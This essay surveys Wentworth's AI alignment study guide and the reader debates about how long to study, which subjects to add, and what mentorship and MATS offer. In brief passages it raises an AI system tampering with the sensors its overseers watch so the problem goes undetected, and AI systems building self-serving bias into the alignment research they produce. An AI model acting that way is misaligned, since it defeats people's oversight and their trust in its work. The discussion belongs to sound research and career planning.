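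A reader can follow this knowing only what the theorem states. But real programs can't search forever, and Levine lists the question of how long a proof they would need to look for as an open problem. Anyone who wants to work on that question also needs to learn the tedious part.

### Subjects the list leaves out

One commenter called stochastic processes, the study of probability over time, the biggest omission. Wentworth had learned a good deal about them through mathematical finance. He thought Markov chains, which are systems that move between states with fixed probabilities, were straightforward for anyone with a good grounding in linear algebra. He has a point about the basics, because the probabilities form a matrix, and multiplying that matrix by itself gives the probabilities after two steps. He also accepted a suggestion to add cryptography.

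Another reader pointed out that the guide omits algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Wentworth had read the standard textbook, by Li and Vitányi, "pretty early on" and had forgotten to include it.

The same reader recommended some philosophy from outside LessWrong, starting with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and the best-known papers of Quine and Daniel Dennett. The guide's closest equivalents are *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and the Sequences. There is a good case for Dennett in particular, because he proposed the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. Levine uses this stance to introduce the mathematics of agency, and biologists take it towards E. coli.

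### Economists' doubts about an advanced model

After the N economists problem, Wentworth suggests dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models. These model the same kind of market over time, with people who plan ahead and random events that upset their plans. He calls them the cutting edge for modelling markets, though he doubts alignment researchers need to go that far. A commenter warned that many economists, including Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, are very sceptical of them.

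Wentworth replied that economists usually make the models too simple, perhaps because they haven't realised that backpropagation could fit more complicated ones to data. He also wanted to model collections of agents rather than forecast economies. Such a collection might be a single person whose conflicting wishes behave like several agents.

The commenter accepted that the purpose matters, but said that the typical model treats everyone as one representative person, so it does badly when differences between people are important. Simulating many separate agents may work better in those cases. There is also too little data on whole economies to fit complicated models safely. Wentworth agreed, and said he normally gives the agents different preferences and beliefs. That largely answers the objection for his purposes, but a student who opens a standard textbook may well find the simpler model.

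### Learning theory since the guide

Learning theory studies when a system that does well on the examples it has seen will also do well on new ones. When a commenter asked about it, Wentworth replied that as far as he knew it had never produced a practically useful result, though he said he might just be unaware of one.

He was too harsh even in 2021. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) had already collected results meant to be both rigorous and useful in practice, and it recommended one of them, the test set bound, for reporting how well a classifier works. For instance, if a classifier makes no mistakes on 100 random examples it has never seen, its true error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. But the bound holds only if future examples come from the same source as the test examples, and much of the worry about alignment is that an AI system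 will behave differently when its circumstances change.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies the theory more directly. Developers usually train an AI system on proxies, imperfect stand-ins for what they want. The paper extends a classic framework to study how many proxies a system must learn from before it does well on others it hasn't seen. Any guarantee still depends on how well the whole family of proxies represents the real goal.

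Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory has had more practical use. It starts from the fact that many settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its error is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, so the settings with error below a given limit form a strip. Making the limit a hundred times smaller makes the strip ten times thinner. If the error were u² + v², those settings would form a disc, and the same change would shrink its area a hundredfold.

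The area of the strip is proportional to the error limit raised to the power ½, and the area of the disc is proportional to the limit raised to the power 1. That power is the learning coefficient, and a lower one means a simpler solution. Researchers can estimate a local version of the coefficient around a trained network's weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, the local coefficient can reveal differences between models that do about equally well in training. This could matter for alignment, because two systems that perform alike might work quite differently inside.

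The best test so far gave mixed results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how the language model Pythia-1B learns to match brackets. They interfered with parts of the model to find which were responsible, then compared the results with measurements of the error around the weights of all 144 components at 154 points in training. As a component's importance changed, the steepness of the error around its weights tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51.

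Much of that was a trend shared by the whole model, and steepness is an older measure that doesn't depend on singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more informative about particular components but didn't track the growth of a bracket-matching component once it had formed. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard way of estimating the coefficient in models this large moves the weights so far that the model's predictions change.

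Other researchers use the theory to connect what a model learns with its training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a model's structure. *Patterning* (2026) relates the two using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the data. But *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes that earlier work had established the method only in very small language models.

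Learning theory has given alignment researchers something to measure, though none of this shows that it has made a deployed AI system safer. A student choosing subjects now has more reason to include it than Wentworth saw in 2021. Learning theory also strengthens the case for studying pure mathematics, since Watanabe built his theory on algebraic geometry, which takes a good deal of abstract algebra to learn.

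## How much to study before starting research

A reader who was quitting a job to study full-time asked Wentworth how long the guide would take. He replied that most of the material had taken him five or six years, counting a year or two of high school and four years of college. He didn't think anyone could cut more than a year or two from that without much better study material. He had tried writing some, a set of exercises called framing practica, and found it very slow work. He also warned that others could take a lot longer, since he had learned far more in college than the vast majority of people he knew.

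The reader guessed that a person working alone, at their own pace, could go twice as fast. Wentworth found this plausible, but didn't expect it to work for "everyone or even most people". So *Study Guide* could take anywhere from about three years to well over six, though someone with a technical degree has already done part of it. Alignment researchers disagree sharply about whether a newcomer should wait that long before starting research.

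### The case for years of study

Wentworth made his bluntest case for long preparation in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 postmortem on the field. He thinks most alignment researchers choose easy problems, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

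Wentworth imagines two researchers who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most people left in the field will be working on easy problems.

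A third researcher, Carol, reaches a deep difficulty in Alice's problem. If an AI system tampers with the sensors people use to watch it, they may never detect that anything is wrong. She wonders for a few seconds whether people could manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier.

In Wentworth's experience, some people do see somewhere to start, most notably physicists. He puts the necessary ability and knowledge at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, but he doesn't insist on a doctorate, which he doesn't have himself. In the comments he explained that he had physicists in mind mostly because they know so much applied mathematics and can borrow tools from it. This repeats his argument for breadth, which still depends on people noticing when a tool applies.

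Wentworth had also tried to train people who lacked this background. He concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study".

### The case for starting within a year

Akash and Thomas Larsen took nearly the opposite view in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, posted in September 2022. Their seventh trap is spending too much time on the mathematics and computer science behind alignment, and one of their examples is trying to complete Wentworth's guide. They write that such study normally takes several years, but that a newcomer can get near "the frontier of alignment knowledge" in about six months to a year. They still recommend learning linear algebra, multivariable differentiation, probability theory and basic machine learning "very well", and then learning other things as the research requires them.

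The other traps help explain why. Akash and Larsen think some kinds of new ideas come more easily before a person has read all the literature, because it is hard afterwards to ignore how other people see the problem. They also worry about people who try to get better at machine learning without knowing which problem they will use it on, how long to spend, or how they will decide when to stop.

Akash and Larsen suggest trying to solve the whole alignment problem early instead. In an exercise called an alignment game tree, a few friends propose a solution, look for a way to break it, patch it and repeat. Akash and Larsen expect the solutions to be bad, but the participants learn which obstacles keep coming back. That gives a student a reason to choose one subject over another, which is hard to get from a list of forty subjects.

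Several commenters worried about time. One expected a critical point in AI within ten years, and another noted that if human-level AI is only two or three years away, two years of preparation would use up most of the remaining time. To calculate the size of this effect, suppose one person studies for a year and another for six, and both then do research until it is too late for it to matter.

| Years left | Research years after one year of study | Research years after six years of study | How much more the second person must achieve per year to catch up |
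|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 times as much |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 times as much |
| 30 | 29 | 24 | 1.2 times as much |

If thirty years remain, a modest gain in ability is enough to justify the extra study, but if only seven remain, the gain has to be enormous. This calculation assumes that the first person makes some progress. If Wentworth is right that people without the background can't get started on the core problems at all, their six or nine years of research on those problems add nothing, and the longer preparation is better even on a short deadline.

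Another commenter defended long study because they thought useful new ideas, especially in new fields, had come from people with a wide and deep education that took years to acquire. They pointed out that many people who have made important contributions to alignment have doctorates. They also doubted that being able to engage with the existing research was worth much, since nobody is close to solving the problem.

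### What "the frontier" means

This dispute comes partly from different ideas of a newcomer's goal. Akash and Larsen's six months to a year is the time it takes to catch up with what alignment researchers know, which is believable for a young field. Physics takes much longer because there is much more to learn. Wentworth wants newcomers to be able to make progress where existing researchers can't, and that could take many years even for someone who could catch up in one.

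Akash and Larsen also want newcomers to attack the core problems, but they disagree with Wentworth about what an early attempt is good for. In Wentworth's story, Alice discovers within months that she can't make progress, and leaves. Akash and Larsen would have her use the failure to decide what to learn next.

Wentworth has no real reason to object to this, since he chose most of his own subjects with particular problems in mind. He also writes that advanced projects give practice in large parts of the list at once. A student could sensibly spend a month or two on an alignment problem early on, then return to the textbooks with a better idea of what they still need to learn. It would be a mistake to treat an early failure as proof that one is unsuited to the work.

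### Finding a mentor

One commenter on the guide called the list "legitimately too big" for anyone to cover in a reasonable time. They advised students to approach established researchers directly and trust their guidance, which they thought made recommending particular books more or less obsolete. The commenter also compared the guide to advice to "roll up" one's own doctoral programme. They didn't mean this as an insult, but thought research this difficult goes best with peers, advisers and outside feedback. Wentworth liked the comparison and repeated it three years later as a sign that he had reached the necessary level without the degree.

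An adviser can tell a student which chapters to skip and when to stop reading, which students often judge poorly. Another commenter recommended an interactive textbook on formal proof because it had given them "a very thorough foundation". Two years later someone, apparently the same person, added that it was funny they had ever thought so.

The obvious way to get an adviser is to do a doctorate. In a separate discussion, a LessWrong commenter argued that academia is the only system that will produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, and that MATS is tiny by comparison. MATS also offers much shorter supervision. Its 2026 fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding.

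*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 38% of the 63 scholars in that cohort considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. This is some support for the commenter's advice, but a survey of people with mentors can't show how they would have done without one.

MATS also tries to combine mentorship with wide study. In April 2023, a MATS staff member replying to *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* called this approach the "T-model of research". Breadth, the bar of the T, means surveying the literature, building a toolbox of knowledge and noticing gaps. Depth means forming a hypothesis that an experiment or argument could test, and following it through. The third element is originality, which includes working out how AI might cause harm and reasoning backwards to a research problem. For a list of relevant disciplines, the staff member linked to Wentworth's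 guide. The letter's writer suggested adding a "much fuller" one.

The T-model is a reasonable account of what a researcher needs, but it leaves out how long the breadth should take to acquire. A programme of a few months can't include several years of courses. The letter's writer made a similar complaint about scientific judgement, which university students absorb from their advisers over several years, and wanted MATS to teach it directly in seminars. The programme probably suits people who have already completed much of their technical education.

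### Technical knowledge and tolerance of confusion

In a long reply to the postmortem, a commenter doubted that physics was the right preparation. They thought the rare quality was a willingness to stay confused. They wrote that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times, including the week before he succeeded. In their view, someone doing this sort of work has to judge for themselves what makes sense, invent new concepts, and spend years with little to show for it. They advised against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress.

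Another commenter distrusted this because they wanted to believe it. They noted that Einstein is a success story, and that many equally obsessed people may have been obsessed with the wrong thing. They also hadn't seen promising work from anyone who had these traits but wasn't visibly very clever.

Wentworth's physicists raise the same problem. His main example is the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. They had already chosen to work in the field and found something to do there, so they aren't evidence of how an ordinary physics postdoc would do.

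One commenter organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction, and tried to recruit on talent by seeking out International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. They reported that the people who did well in the long run were the motivated ones, not the top students. This is evidence against recruiting on raw intelligence, but weaker evidence about the value of study, because a gifted twenty-year-old may not yet know much control theory or economics.

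One person asked Wentworth whether someone could learn the subtler skills of a doctorate alone. They expected broad knowledge to be the easy part, since it comes from textbooks, and writing to improve with practice and feedback. They were more worried about solving new problems, because textbook exercises feel "meant-to-be-solved" and a student can become very good at them without learning to do anything else.

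Wentworth replied that broad technical knowledge is "the main requisite" and that self-study can, in principle, supply the large majority of it. He said that most people who fail at self-study do so because they lose motivation. He suggested practicing with new problems by picking some interesting ones, preferably not in AI, and working on them for a while.

This argument is more convincing about knowledge than about the rest. It also partly supports his critics, since a person who can study alone for five years must already be persistent. If such people become good researchers, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the mathematics and how much to their temperament. Knowledge may in turn make people more persistent, because someone who knows many tools has more things to try and can stay with a confusing problem for longer.

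Another commenter proposed practising both together by writing the textbook instead of reading it, and looking at existing material only when badly stuck. Rediscovering a known result is hard, but much easier than solving a research problem. The commenter admitted that this method was very slow. Someone else objected that it would be impossible in mathematics, where a single chapter may contain the life's work of several people.

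Funding also affects the choice. A researcher in the same discussion thought almost all junior researchers spend too long producing papers, partly because short grants require visible progress. The researcher recommended learning first to anyone with stable funding, such as a doctoral student, but still saw value in one good early paper because it makes the next application easier.

### Is Wentworth right about newcomers?

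Wentworth blames the field's condition mainly on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He says these clubs attract fairly ordinary science students from fairly ordinary universities, who don't yet have the skills to start on the core problems.

In LessWrong's review of 2024 posts, one user gave *The Field of AI Alignment* minus four points and said that Wentworth was wrong about several verifiable facts, including the technical background of MATS scholars. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that of the 60 scholars in summer 2023, 88% had at least a bachelor's degree, 13% had a doctorate, and another 20% were studying for a master's or a doctorate.

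The figures support the reviewer's point that few MATS scholars were undergraduates, but they don't refute Wentworth's claim about skill. Wentworth's Alice and Bob have degrees too, and at least two-thirds of the scholars had no doctorate and were not in graduate school. On paper, most were well short of a physics postdoc.

They may not matter much for the kind of work most scholars do. A MATS staff member has described a shift from theory towards experiments, and thinks the programme is improving mainly at training people who make steady progress by running experiments. Wentworth did not intend the guide for those people.

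The reviewer also argued, more fundamentally, that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. One of ILIAD's organisers, though flattered by his praise, thought it silly to dismiss mainstream research wholesale and named several lines of work they found exciting. A more favourable reviewer, who rated the post +4, liked the account of researchers flinching from hard problems but thought people could do great work by following well-developed curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution. If these critics are right, a person with a year's training can already do useful research, and only those drawn to the hardest theoretical questions need consider Wentworth's five or six years.

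Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, doesn't believe a doctorate is necessary for AI safety research. Kidd entered the field with a doctorate in physics and describes having to confront personal limitations many times since, so having one doesn't guarantee that a researcher is fully prepared.

### What happened to people who tried

Four years after Wentworth posted the guide, a reader returned to say that it described what they had studied. They enjoyed having a toolkit based on applied mathematics and linear algebra, and found it very useful for modelling the world. The only other tool they had found extremely useful was category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They said it remained to be seen "whether it actually works or not for improving the world". The comment is good evidence that a person can cover this material and be glad they did, but it doesn't include any research results.

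Others have linked to the guide in posts about planning their own self-study, choosing a college, or testing their ability while keeping a full-time job, so people do consult it when making these decisions. Its success rate is impossible to estimate because those who gave up early have little reason to write about it.

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth trained about a dozen people through MATS. They played the alignment game tree, spent two days learning to imagine what Wentworth would say about an idea, and repeated the exercise for a day with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They also argued over ideas in teams. Wentworth encouraged them to switch to new problems and strategies, and most did. He thought the biggest success was getting them through the early stages of thinking about alignment more quickly.

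This fits his later conclusion fairly well. In one summer he could change which problems people worked on, but by his own account he couldn't replace years of technical education. However, he was judging his own students without a comparison group. His results are also about short training rather than the guide, since nobody could have worked through the guide in that time.

### Planning five years ahead in 2026

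A high-school student who began the guide when it appeared would be finishing about now, and one who begins in December 2026 would finish in 2031 or 2032. AI systems already prove major theorems and do a growing share of AI research, so the same sort of work may not be available by then. This strengthens the case for starting research early, as the first row of the table suggests.

It also changes which parts of the education are worth having. AI systems can now work out many of the details that Wentworth told students to leave until they were needed, including long proofs. They may also come to do much of the noticing, since they have learned material from more fields than any student could. That would remove much of the advantage Wentworth expected from breadth.

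People will still have to decide whether a piece of mathematics describes the right thing. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition of agency, but that check doesn't show whether the definition captures what people mean by an agent. Judging that requires knowing enough mathematics to read the definition and enough examples, from cells to markets, to test it against. Long practice at calculation looks less valuable than it did in 2021.

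The open letter predicted that AI companies would have AI systems produce alignment research and human scientists review it. Those scientists would need to catch any self-serving bias that a system had worked into the results. A reviewer who knows only what the system has taught them would struggle to do that. A neuroscience-trained reader of the guide saw a smaller version of this problem in using language models as tutors. The models could explain code and help fix it, but a beginner wouldn't know when an answer was made up.

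Language models have become much better tutors since Wentworth said that only much better study material could save more than a year or two. He was thinking of material that somebody would have to write, but a tutor that can produce a new explanation or exercise on request may be a good substitute. If so, his estimate of five or six years is too high for a student starting today.
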